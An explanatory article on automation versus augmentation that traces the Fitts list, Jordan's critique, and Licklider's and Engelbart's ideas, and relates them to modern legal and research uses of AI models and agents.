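# Automation and Augmentation: Two Ways of Designing Machines for People

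## What automation and augmentation mean

Automation and augmentation are two aims a designer can have when bringing a machine into someone's work. Automation gives the machine a job that a person did or could do, while augmentation makes the person more capable. Psychologists and engineers developed the contrast between the 1950s and the 1980s, with air traffic control, industrial plants and the first interactive computers in mind, and it now comes up when companies decide how to use AI. Most systems mix the two, which is one reason the terms cause confusion.

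Suppose a company wants a supplier's contract checked before signing it. The company could use a program that compares every clause with company policy, rewrites the clauses that depart from it, and returns a version for the company to sign without a lawyer reading it. Or it could give the same program to a lawyer, who reads the contract, asks the program for weak points and alternative wordings, and rejects half of what it returns.

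Both arrangements now work tolerably well. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by the same team in which large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reviewed contracts on their own. They matched or beat the accuracy of junior lawyers and outsourcing firms, faster and for less money. *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025), an account of a contract-drafting study in the trade publication Artificial Lawyer, reports that lawyers alone scored 56.7% for reliability, AI tools alone 57%, and lawyers using the tools 61.5%.

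Scores like these leave out most of what separates the two arrangements. When the program works alone, it does all the reading and rewriting, and the only decisions people make are the ones they made when they wrote the policy. Nobody at the company learns anything about the contract. When a lawyer works with the program, they share the reading, the lawyer decides on each clause, and the lawyer may learn more about contracts. But a lawyer in a hurry can accept every suggestion, which effectively automates the review even though the company still pays a lawyer.

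### The two definitions

Writers on automation took a long time to agree on what the word means. A review of aviation automation by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, starts with a definition from 1956, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". It then gives Charles Billings's 1991 definition, under which automation controls a function or task without human intervention. Taken literally, Billings's definition would exclude an autopilot that the pilot keeps adjusting.

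Later writers tend to credit the definition of automation to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who worked at the Catholic University of America and the technology company Honeywell, on the use and misuse of automation. Writers use the definition in a narrow and a wide form. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 guide for designers uses the narrow form, which counts a function as automation only if it was "formerly carried out by a human". In the wide form, automation is a machine carrying out, fully or partly, a function that a person did or could do.

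The wide definition is more useful because it covers both partial replacement and work that no person does yet. An automatic gearbox changes gear while the driver still steers, and a program that finds the termination clause in a contract has automated part of the review even if a lawyer does the rest. A program might also reread all ten thousand contracts in a company's archive every night to find which ones a new law affects. People could do that, but no company ever hired them to, so the narrow definition would not count it as automation.

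Under a definition this broad, nearly every useful tool automates something, even a pocket calculator. You therefore can't tell much about what is left for the person to do from the label "automation."

Augmentation means increasing a person's capability to understand and solve problems by improving tools, language, methods and training together. The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out this idea in 1962. Automation concerns who carries out a function, while augmentation concerns what happens to a person's abilities, so a single system can do both. For example, a calculator automates arithmetic, which gives an engineer time to try out more designs.

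### Four questions in one

People who disagree about whether a system automates or augments are often answering different questions. One person may be considering what the machine does, while another is considering who has authority over the result, whose capability grows, or whether someone loses a job. The same system can count as automation by one of these criteria and augmentation by another.

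*The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Quinn Emanuel, a large American law firm, has changed the way it prepares legal memos. Associates, who are junior lawyers, used to spend days researching and writing a memo, with a citation for every sentence, before a senior lawyer saw it. Now an AI model writes the draft and the associates check it. The drafting is automated under any of the definitions above.

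Authority has hardly moved, though. The associates still answer for the accuracy of the memo and its citations, as they did when they wrote it themselves. Under the FAA's guide, designers of aviation systems likewise must not remove the user from command, however much of the work the automation does, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail. Authority on paper can still differ from authority in practice, as when an associate approves every draft without reading it.

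It is harder to say whose capability grows. Chris Kercher, the Quinn Emanuel litigator whom Kahn interviewed, thinks the most senior lawyers often get the most out of AI, because they know what to ask for and can quickly tell whether an argument would persuade a particular judge. His view fits the economic model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), in which a tool for thinking substitutes for skill at carrying out a task and may or may not complement judgment, depending on the tool. So the same program could make a partner with thirty years of experience far more productive while taking away the work through which an associate would have developed judgment.

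University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 upper-level law students had to synthesise source materials, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo. One group did most of this without AI, and the other used AI at key stages. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, reports that students who used AI early on did better later, even after it was taken away. The result surprised the researchers. It is encouraging evidence that people can keep some of the benefit of a machine's help after the help ends, though a sequence of exercises can't show what happens over ten years of practice.

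A designer's intentions do little to determine how a tool affects jobs. *Parthenon Law* (2026) presents an AI agent for legal work that is meant to speed up a supervising lawyer, not replace one. An AI agent uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little direction in between. The paper puts the cost of a legal matter at $0.81 for the agent and $4,399 for people. The human figure is an estimate based on assumed hours at $349 each, and neither figure includes the time a lawyer would spend checking the result. A gap that large could still lead a firm to take on more clients or to employ fewer lawyers, and the software's design doesn't determine which.

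### Dividing the work: the Fitts list

Before the debate about AI and lawyers, engineers building systems that combined people and machines had to decide which tasks to give to each, a problem known as function allocation. Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* (Japanese for "function allocation"), describes three older ways of doing it. A designer can automate everything possible and leave the rest to people, which is called leftover allocation. A designer can also choose the split that costs least to build and run, or compare people and machines on each task and give it to whichever is better.

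*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is the classic source for comparing the abilities of people and machines. Ten psychologists wrote this report on the future of American air traffic control, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it. It considers how large a part people might play, from a fully automatic system with no human operators to one in which people make the decisions with the help of much better displays, computers and communications, which is close to what augmentation came to mean. To help planners choose, it lists what people do better and what machines do better.

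| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
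| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

The entries were based on a mixture of experiment and informed opinion, as Fitts and colleagues acknowledged in the report. The human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. Fitts and colleagues also hedged their comparisons, saying that nobody could foresee what machines people would build later.

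The hedge was wise, because humans no longer surpass machines at much of what the left-hand column lists. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) put the entries to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries, who on the whole already placed machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion, not ability, but the opinion has held up on memory at least. In 1951, machines were poor at selective recall, which means finding the one relevant thing at the right moment. Legal research is a fair test of that, and in a comparison by the evaluation company Vals AI, reported by Kahn, four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% while lawyers with digital search tools scored 69%. Critics pointed out that the comparison omitted some of the best-known legal products, which casts more doubt on the ranking of the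 tools than on the result for the lawyers.

Machines can now also reason inductively, by which Fitts and colleagues meant forming general principles from masses of data. They wrote that nobody had built a machine that could do this, but machine learning, the technique behind current AI, does it routinely.

That leaves improvisation and judgment. The 1951 argument for human flexibility was that a machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for. This is no longer true of systems that write their own plans and programs. Whether people keep a lead here is disputed. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that people do better on long tasks that demand high reliability, on genuinely new problems and in knowing when they are wrong. But most of the tests they cite date from 2025 or before. They also report that the length of task AI could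 complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, and they concede that the human lead has been shrinking, so those scores are a poor guide to how people and AI compare at the end of 2026.

The right-hand column has held up much better, except that Fitts and colleagues prized machines for doing a routine job the same way every time, which language models don't reliably do. Margondai and colleagues note that in Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which AI models ran a simple simulated business over a long period, results varied widely from run to run, and every model had some runs that collapsed beyond recovery. The list also omits handling ordinary objects, which may now be the safest human advantage. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which the same paper cites.

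### Jordan's objection

Updating the entries does not address a deeper complaint about the list. By the early 1960s, some of its users were frustrated, including Swain and Wohl, who concluded that no adequate systematic method for allocating functions existed and that, in ten years of work, nobody had come closer to one than Fitts did in 1951. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan took up their complaint and asked why there had been no progress.

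Jordan accepted the facts in the list but objected to the comparison. To compare a person with a machine, you have to describe the person in a machine's terms, such as errors per hour or response time. But once engineers can describe a function that exactly, they can generally build a machine that performs it better. A designer who applied the comparison to every entry in the list would therefore leave people out of the system. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but completely inflexible. Designers should therefore ask how to combine them instead of which performs better.

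Fitts had seen the same difficulty. In 1962 he wrote that if we understood how a person performs a function, we ought to be able to build a device that does it as well or better, and he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Defenders of the list can reasonably reply that an engineer can use it to decide whether a machine should hold an aircraft's altitude, which the advice that people and machines complement each other doesn't help with.

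Two of Jordan's premises no longer hold. Engineers can now automate a function without describing it exactly, because an AI system can learn it from examples, and machines now have some flexibility. Jordan's point about combining people and machines holds up better, and the contract-drafting figures support it. Lawyers alone and tools alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points, while lawyers using the tools did over four points better than either. A designer who compared only lawyers with tools would have had little reason to choose one over the other, and would have missed the advantage of combining them. Later critics went further than Jordan and argued that automation changes the work left to people rather than just reducing it.

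### Operators, cockpits and control rooms

Most of the early evidence on this subject comes from cockpits, air traffic control and the control rooms of industrial plants. In these settings, the operator is the person who runs, monitors or takes over from an automated system. A pilot using autopilot is an operator, and so is a technician watching the gauges of a chemical plant.

Fitts and colleagues warned that people with little to do grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Designers therefore take a risk if they assume that an operator can watch a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. Fitts and colleagues proposed that people do the work while machines monitor them, with the power to veto their actions and prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Half a century later, however, the FAA's guide advised that users should be able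 to override an automated veto unless there is too little time for a person to decide.

Some terms from this research are now used wherever people supervise machines. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. For example, an air traffic controller who takes over in an emergency needs to know where the aircraft are and where they were a short time before. Complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants because it has usually been right. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, or overreliance on automation. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. The 1951 report gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and gets worse at flying by hand.

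Some of these ideas apply better than others to office work. A pilot who loses track of the situation may have seconds to recover, while a lawyer who loses track of a contract can reread it. Complacency can develop without an emergency, and a long run of good drafts could make anyone complacent. Deskilling may even be a worse problem in the office, because the pilots in the 1951 example at least learned to fly by hand before they relied on the autopilot, whereas a new associate who checks memos from the first day may never have written one.

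## Licklider's case for a partnership between people and computers

Three years before Jordan urged engineers to combine people and machines, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described how the two might be combined for mental work. Fano's *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* recounts that he made his name in both the psychology of hearing and computer science. In 1957 he joined Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm in Massachusetts, and asked one of its founders to buy a digital computer. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is eight pages long and contains very little data, but people still cite it when they argue that AI should work with people instead of replacing them.

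### The fig tree and its insect

"Man-Computer Symbiosis" begins with a fig tree that only one species of insect can pollinate. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree can't reproduce without the insect and the insect can't eat without the tree. Licklider borrowed the biological term for this relationship, symbiosis, which his dictionary defined as a close union of two "dissimilar organisms". He hoped that people and computers would one day be coupled very tightly and that together they would think as no human brain ever had.

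Licklider's analogy implies more mutual dependence than his argument needs, since a scientist can still think without a computer. It matters more that the two partners are dissimilar. Just as a fig tree that could pollinate itself wouldn't need the insect, a computer that could do everything its user does might not need the user.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. The first was the "mechanically extended man", which J. D. North of the British aircraft maker Boulton Paul had written about. Here the machines are only tools that extend a person's arm or eye. The person supplies the initiative and direction, integrates the work and decides what counts as success.

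In the reverse arrangement, the "humanly extended machine", engineers set out to automate a whole system and then bring in people to do whatever proved impractical to automate. Inagaki's leftover allocation produces jobs like these, and Bainbridge later explained why they are hard to do well. Licklider had in mind SAGE, the computer network for American air defence that went into operation in 1958. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes a report from that year in which Licklider complained that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

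Whether a system helps people depends on which people you mean. Licklider pointed out that every machine is supposed to help somebody, even if only somebody outside the system. SAGE was meant to protect the whole country, but its operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Similarly, a program that drafts legal memos could help the client and the senior lawyer while an associate spends the day checking its citations.

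Kita concludes that Licklider used the phrase "man–computer symbiosis" to express his opposition to automation. Licklider did oppose full automation, in which machines also make the decisions, but he was happy to automate much of the work leading up to a decision. By the definitions used so far, his proposal is both automation and augmentation, because the machine takes over the plotting and the person becomes able to solve harder problems.

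### A time study with one subject

To make his case, Licklider had to show that what computers did well would help people think. He looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, like the ones engineers made of factory jobs, and found nothing comparable. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mainly keeping records, and he gave up recording everything in the detail he had planned.

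Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent much more time finding information than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them. He once wanted to compare six sets of experimental results on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, after which it took him only a few seconds to see what he needed to know.

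Licklider's evidence is thin, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He was both the observer and the only subject, and he gave no breakdown of hours or rule for separating thinking from preparing to think. The study can show that one capable scientist spent most of his time on drudgery, but we can't use it to estimate the share for scientists in general, then or now.

Even if the 85 per cent figure is right, it only sets an upper limit on how much a computer could help him. If a machine had done all of that work instantly, he could have spent his whole day on the other 15 per cent and got through 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as many problems. If it had done only half, he would have got through about 1.7 times as many. Time spent explaining the job to the machine would reduce the gain further, and his hours with the assistant suggest that explaining takes a while.

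It's also doubtful that all of this work was clerical. Schirvar (2023), in *Machinery for managers*, reads the study as the complaint of a man exhausted by paperwork, and places it in a long history of people redrawing the line between clerical and intellectual work. People used to consider calculation an intelligent skill, for example, but came to see it as mindless after the mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided it among workers in revolutionary France. In the speech example, somebody had to notice that the definitions differed and work out how to convert between them, which takes some knowledge of acoustics. A program that got the conversion wrong could have given Licklider a graph that looked right but led him to a false answer.

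Licklider wrote that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on clerical feasibility, more than on intellectual capability. If other scientists were like him, computers would change which questions they asked as well as how quickly they answered them.

### Finding the question and keeping up with events

Programmers in 1960 had to foresee every alternative. If something unforeseen came up, the computation stopped until somebody extended the program. That was fine for a problem someone had already formulated, but Licklider's first aim was for computers to help earlier, while the person was still working out what the problem was. He thought people could solve many problems faster by guided trial and error, with the computer showing flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. He also thought people couldn't formulate some problems at all without a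 machine.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes a recent case of scientific discovery as the "perfect modern realization" of this aim. It also suggests that AI succeeds when it helps people formulate problems and fails when it automates their judgment. One successful case can show that AI can succeed by helping people formulate problems, but it is little evidence of how often this happens and no evidence that automating judgment fails.

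The other aim was to let people think with a computer in real time, in a way closer to talking a problem through with a colleague. Licklider asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the day. You formulate your problem today and spend tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. You get a sheet of paper 20 feet long, full of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. By then the battle is over.

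Programmers no longer cause the delay, but AI agents have brought some of it back. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, compare a slow agent to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. At best, you can delegate to that person rather than have a conversation. An agent that works alone for an hour may produce a better answer than one that replies at once, so the two aims can now conflict. The person gets more done but has less chance to change the question halfway through.

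### Who does what

Licklider expected the contributions of people and computers to blend so completely in some work that nobody could separate them. Where they could be separated, he divided them roughly as follows.

| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set goals and supply the motivation | Turn hypotheses into models and test them against data |
| Frame hypotheses and ask questions | Calculate, transform data and plot graphs |
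| Choose the criteria and judge the results | Simulate mechanisms and display how they behave |
| Recall that somebody once did relevant work | Retrieve information and answer questions |
| Handle very rare situations and fill gaps in the program | Make simple statistical evaluations of possible actions |

Some of the entries match the Fitts list, in which Fitts and colleagues compared performance on separate tasks. Licklider was instead describing an exchange, in which a person's rough hypothesis becomes the computer's model and the model's behaviour prompts the next hypothesis.

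Licklider assigned rare situations to people because, taken together, these situations are not so rare. Suppose a system has a thousand possible faults, each with an independent one in ten thousand chance of happening on a given day. At least one will happen on about one day in ten. A programmer in 1960 couldn't prepare for all thousand, so somebody had to be there to improvise.

Modern AI research shows a division of work much like the one in Licklider's table. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August. The agents mostly wrote code at first, and later took on more technical help and monitoring of experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. This doesn't show that people are better at planning,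 because a company might keep those decisions for people however good its agents were.

### What had to be built first

None of this was possible with the equipment of 1960, and Licklider listed what was missing. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, so many users would have to share it through time-sharing, in which the machine switches between them. His group at BBN built one of the earliest time-sharing systems, which at first served two users. In 1962 he went to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency to run its new computing programme, and he used its budget to promote time-sharing. In his preface to the Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), Robert Taylor credits that programme with leading the way to commercial time-sharing in the late 1960s and to computer networks in the mid-1970s.

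Time-sharing interfered with Licklider's other goals. Kita points out that the early systems couldn't support heavy use of graphical displays, which Licklider also wanted, and that the computer designer Wesley Clark opposed time-sharing at MIT because he thought it had serious limitations. When Licklider funded Engelbart in 1963, he had Engelbart connect to a distant shared machine instead of the local computer Engelbart had asked for. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive.

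Licklider was too pessimistic about computer memory. He calculated that storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and cost billions of dollars, and concluded that computers would hold the numbers and references while libraries kept the books. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which ordinary personal computers could store by the early 1990s. He also wanted computers to find information by name or by pattern without searching through everything in order. Databases and search engines had made that routine by the end of the 1990s.

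Licklider complained that people generally had little better than an electric typewriter for communicating with computers. He wanted a desk surface on which person and computer could both draw, and Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, a drawing program with a light pen, came close in 1963. He wrote that much of the interest in talking to computers came from realising that "one can hardly take a military commander or a corporation president away" from work to learn typing. He estimated that real-time partnership through speech would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Several organisations were willing to attempt that in five years, but software that could take dictation at a normal speaking pace reached ordinary buyers only in the late 1990s.

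Language was the last of Licklider's requirements to be met, and it matters most for his argument. He thought the basic difference between human and computer languages "may be the most serious obstacle to true symbiosis". He observed that people give computers a course to follow but give each other goals. A person traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't need every turn written down. Licklider expected that computers would eventually work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, and he saw promise in the early research. Since the early 2020s, language models and the agents built on them have largely removed the language obstacle. But a machine that can work out the steps to a goal can also fill gaps in a program and suggest hypotheses, which were jobs Licklider had given to people. Meeting this requirement therefore weakened the contrast between people and computers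 on which he had based the partnership.

### Ten years or five hundred

Licklider thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the tasks people then considered exclusively human. A program for an IBM computer was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors. So he conceded the distant future to machines and limited his case for partnership to the period before then.

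An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider reasoned that this left five years to develop human-computer symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

Licklider's concession seems sincere, although historians could read it as a tactic. Kita shows that Licklider was competing with AI for Air Force money and presented his own programme as the most practical. But Licklider wrote of conceding the point to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". Kita takes "other" to mean people other than the researchers Licklider had just cited, but it more naturally means that Licklider counted himself among the enthusiasts. His later spending supports that reading, since four of the first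 nine organisations he funded at the Pentagon received money for AI.

Some modern accounts say little about what Licklider thought might follow the partnership between people and computers. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) credits him with the view that intelligent systems would emerge through partnership "rather than autonomous machine intelligence alone", which describes only the interim. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes closer to Licklider's view in notes titled *Licklider 1960* (2023), where he writes that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking about.

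Licklider's argument requires only that the partnership be useful for long enough to justify the work of building it, even if nobody knows when machines will overtake people. He thought ten years of use would justify five years of development. Someone who expects only two years of use might reasonably disagree while accepting everything else he said.

People disagree about that now. OpenAI says its agents can already carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that people should build skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgment. These views are partly compatible. The interim could continue in most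 organisations for years after it ended in the laboratory, because a machine could outdo people at a task long before those organisations reorganised around it.

### Which differences are left

Licklider's whole case rests on people and computers being good at different things. He wrote that computers were very fast and very accurate but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time, while people had many channels working in parallel. Computers are still faster, but the difference in doing many things at once has reversed, at least at work. Some OpenAI researchers now run four or more agents at the same time and have to deal with them one by one.

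He also contrasted flexible people with computers bound by their "pre-programming", much as Jordan did three years later. That contrast is now at most a difference of degree. The language difference has also mostly disappeared for users, who don't need to know binary even though computers still work in it.

The work that remains for people is less tidy than Licklider's list. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. Licklider's computers reliably did what they were programmed to do and nothing else, whereas these agents can attempt almost anything, and it's hard to guess from the outside where they will fail. OpenAI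 also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But success rates generally rose between January and July, so the human share of this work may soon shrink.

People and AI also differ in how they learned the work. Unger and Narayanan point out that programmers have left public records of every step of their work, while law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable free records. A model trained on finished products may produce a good one without being able to show a colleague how to produce it. Such a model would be a poor partner in Licklider's sense, even if its answers were excellent. Companies are trying to close this gap by recording how people work.

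But a partnership only helps if the partners make different mistakes. If a lawyer and a program each miss 10% of the bad clauses in a contract, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If they miss the same clauses, the second reader adds nothing. Two equally skilled readers can therefore make a good team or a useless one, and you can't tell which from a list of what each does best.

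Licklider said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". People can keep that role by insisting on it, whether or not they are better at it, but they can keep their other roles only while their contribution improves the result. Licklider promised that a person and a computer together would do better than "man alone". He had no reason in 1960 to promise that the pair would also do better than the machine alone, which is the comparison that later experimenters had to make.

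## Engelbart's idea of augmenting human intellect

Licklider asked which parts of thinking a computer could take over. Two years later Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, asked what makes people capable of solving hard problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that a lack of intelligence seldom holds people back, and that researchers could redesign many of the other things people depend on.

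SRI and the US Air Force jointly paid for the two-year study behind the report, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. Engelbart's *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) presents the same theory more briefly. It is a book chapter that Rowena Swanson of the Air Force's research office extracted from the report. The chapter leaves out most of the research plan, an experiment with a brick, and a long fictional scene in which a user called Joe demonstrates a future computer system.

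### What counts as an increase in capability

By augmentation, Engelbart meant increasing a person's ability to understand or solve complex problems. The person may do either faster or better, or may understand or solve problems that were previously out of reach. Engelbart had in mind the professional problems of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, "whether the problem situation exists for twenty minutes or twenty years".

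Engelbart's first illustration is an architect at a three-foot-wide screen, planning a building on a steep hillside. The computer, which Engelbart calls the architect's "clerk", redraws the site from any angle and looks up catalogue information. It also works out that one window will throw strong glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. An architect could have calculated that by hand, but few would have thought it worth the trouble. Much of Engelbart's argument depends on people taking steps they would otherwise skip once a computer makes those steps easy.

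Engelbart did not count "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations" as augmentation. A program that finds the termination clause in a contract is such a trick if the lawyer keeps working exactly as before. It becomes part of an augmented system once the lawyer learns to review contracts differently because of it.

Engelbart's definition is less clear about whether a person is augmented if they get a better answer without understanding it. He called increased capability a "mixture" of gains and set no minimum for any of them, so perhaps better solutions are enough. But he also wrote that the purpose of all the work on a problem is to develop the person's understanding until they can take the decisive step. On that stricter interpretation, a program doesn't augment a lawyer who signs the contract it wrote without reading it, even if the contract is excellent.

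### A person with language, tools and methods

Engelbart studied people together with everything they have learned to use. He called this combination H-LAM/T, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the words and symbols for them. Methodology is how the person solves problems, and training is what makes the person able to use the other three. For a lawyer reviewing a contract, the software is an artifact, "indemnity" is part of the language, and reading the definitions first is a method. The lawyer got some of the training in law school.

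People can think and act only in small steps, so they build large processes out of smaller ones. Engelbart called these structures process hierarchies. Finger movements make a pencil stroke, strokes make a letter, and letters go into a memo. Writing the memo may be part of setting up a committee, which may be part of changing a policy. Many of the same steps turn up in different processes, so improving one can affect much of a person's work.

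Engelbart sorted the capabilities behind these processes into three kinds. An explicit-human capability, such as composing a sentence in one's head, operates entirely inside the person. An explicit-artifact capability belongs to a tool that acts without human intervention, as when a typewriter's mechanism prints a letter. A composite capability, such as typing, combines the two. Someone can plan, develop and compose a short memo mentally, and needs tools only to type it and send it out. A complicated memo requires notes and several drafts, so every stage becomes composite.

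The writer of a memo also has to decide which of these steps to take, in what order, and when to stop. Engelbart called this the executive capability. It comes from strategy and learned methods, but also from habit, prejudice and intuition.

Engelbart compared a person's work to that of a network of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hands out the work to subcontractors and supervises them. One person has to fill all these roles, usually without training for most of them, and keeping track of the work leaves less time for doing it. Engelbart therefore expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with the planning and supervising. By contrast, most of the drudgery Licklider found in his time study was work he could have handed to an assistant.

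### The writing machine

To show what happens when one tool in the system changes, Engelbart asked his readers to imagine a fast electric typewriter that prints characters a pencil-shaped stylus can read. When the writer runs the stylus along a line of old text, the machine types a copy. It stores what the stylus has read, so the writer can move ahead of the typing.

Engelbart's idea came from his frustration with his own note cards. For eight years he had kept notes on cards with notched edges, which he could sort with a needle. He once tried to write a memo from a set of these cards, but copying and editing statements from one card to another was so tedious that he wished for a device to transfer strings of words.

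Suppose a lawyer has typed a 20-page argument and wants to move half a page from page 15 to page 2. This shifts the text on pages 2 to 15, so the lawyer must retype all 14 pages, unless they use scissors and glue. At ten minutes a page, retyping takes over two hours. With the writing machine, the lawyer can sweep the stylus over the old pages and let the machine type.

Drafting changes first, because the lawyer can put down thoughts in any order, reread them, add new ones that come to mind, and assemble a cleaner draft from the pieces. The lawyer can also plan differently, trying out three structures to see which works instead of settling on one before typing. Next, keeping files of useful passages becomes worthwhile, and the lawyer both draws on them and adds to them during current work. With good files and easy revision, the lawyer can manage a more complex argument, and might take on a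 case that once looked too complicated to attempt.

The effects also travel downwards. A new way of working can give people a reason to use an ability they had left idle. For example, the lawyer could always have summed up a passage in a few words, but had little reason to label hundreds of passages before there was a file to search.

None of these later changes happens automatically. A lawyer could use the same machine to paste old arguments into new cases without thinking about either. This is why Engelbart wanted to redesign methods and training along with the tools. Word processors can now do everything the writing machine did, but people can still use them just to type and correct text.

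A secretary who used to retype the drafts might reasonably say that the machine automates copying. The machine augments the lawyer's work higher in the hierarchy, in the arguments the lawyer can now construct.

### A pencil tied to a brick

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits how its members see the world. Engelbart hypothesized that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads, such as pencil and paper, also shape both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He tested this with a worse writing tool because he found that simpler than imagining the consequences of a better one.

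Engelbart reasoned that brains like ours could have evolved in a world where the neatest writing tool was as unwieldy as a brick. So he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it, which he called an attempt to "de-augment" the individual. They wrote more slowly and less precisely than with an ordinary pencil, and had to write larger to write quickly. Writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm.

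He then imagined a civilisation that had only brick pencils. Commerce and government would have kept different records and so developed differently. People would have written out fewer calculations and long arguments, and some would have given up on extending knowledge. Their symbols would probably have taken much less movement to write.

The experiment showed only that writing with a brick is slow and tiring. Engelbart inferred the rest, and he claimed only slight support for his hypothesis. Inferring the benefit of better tools from the harm of worse ones also has a weakness, because losing a good tool can do great harm even if a better one would do little good. A short-sighted driver can't read a road sign without glasses, for example, but wearing a second pair over the first doesn't help. The experiment makes it plausible that people owe a lot to pencils, but it doesn't show how much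 more they would gain from computers.

### Bush's memex and Ashby's amplifier

Engelbart took some of these ideas from earlier writers. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush had described the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books and papers on microfilm and let the owner link any two items into a named trail. A researcher studying why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades could link an encyclopedia article to a history and then to a textbook on elasticity, and years later give a friend a copy of the trail. Engelbart quoted Bush's account of the memex in full. He noted that people could do much the same with ordinary photographs and filing cabinets, but that it would take longer than their memory and patience would last.

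The phrase "intelligence amplifier" came from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, who wrote in 1956 about designing one. Engelbart first rejected the phrase because he wasn't trying to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole H-LAM/T system. Someone could therefore be far more capable with a computer and no more capable than before once it was switched off. Engelbart's definition doesn't require the benefit to outlast the tool, though it did for the Minnesota law students.

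### Improving the tools that improve tools

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. Their material has an unambiguous form that a computer can work on, and it is easy to check whether a program works. They would also be working on their own tools. He proposed letting four to six people develop whatever made them better at the programming their research required, so that each improvement would help them make the next.

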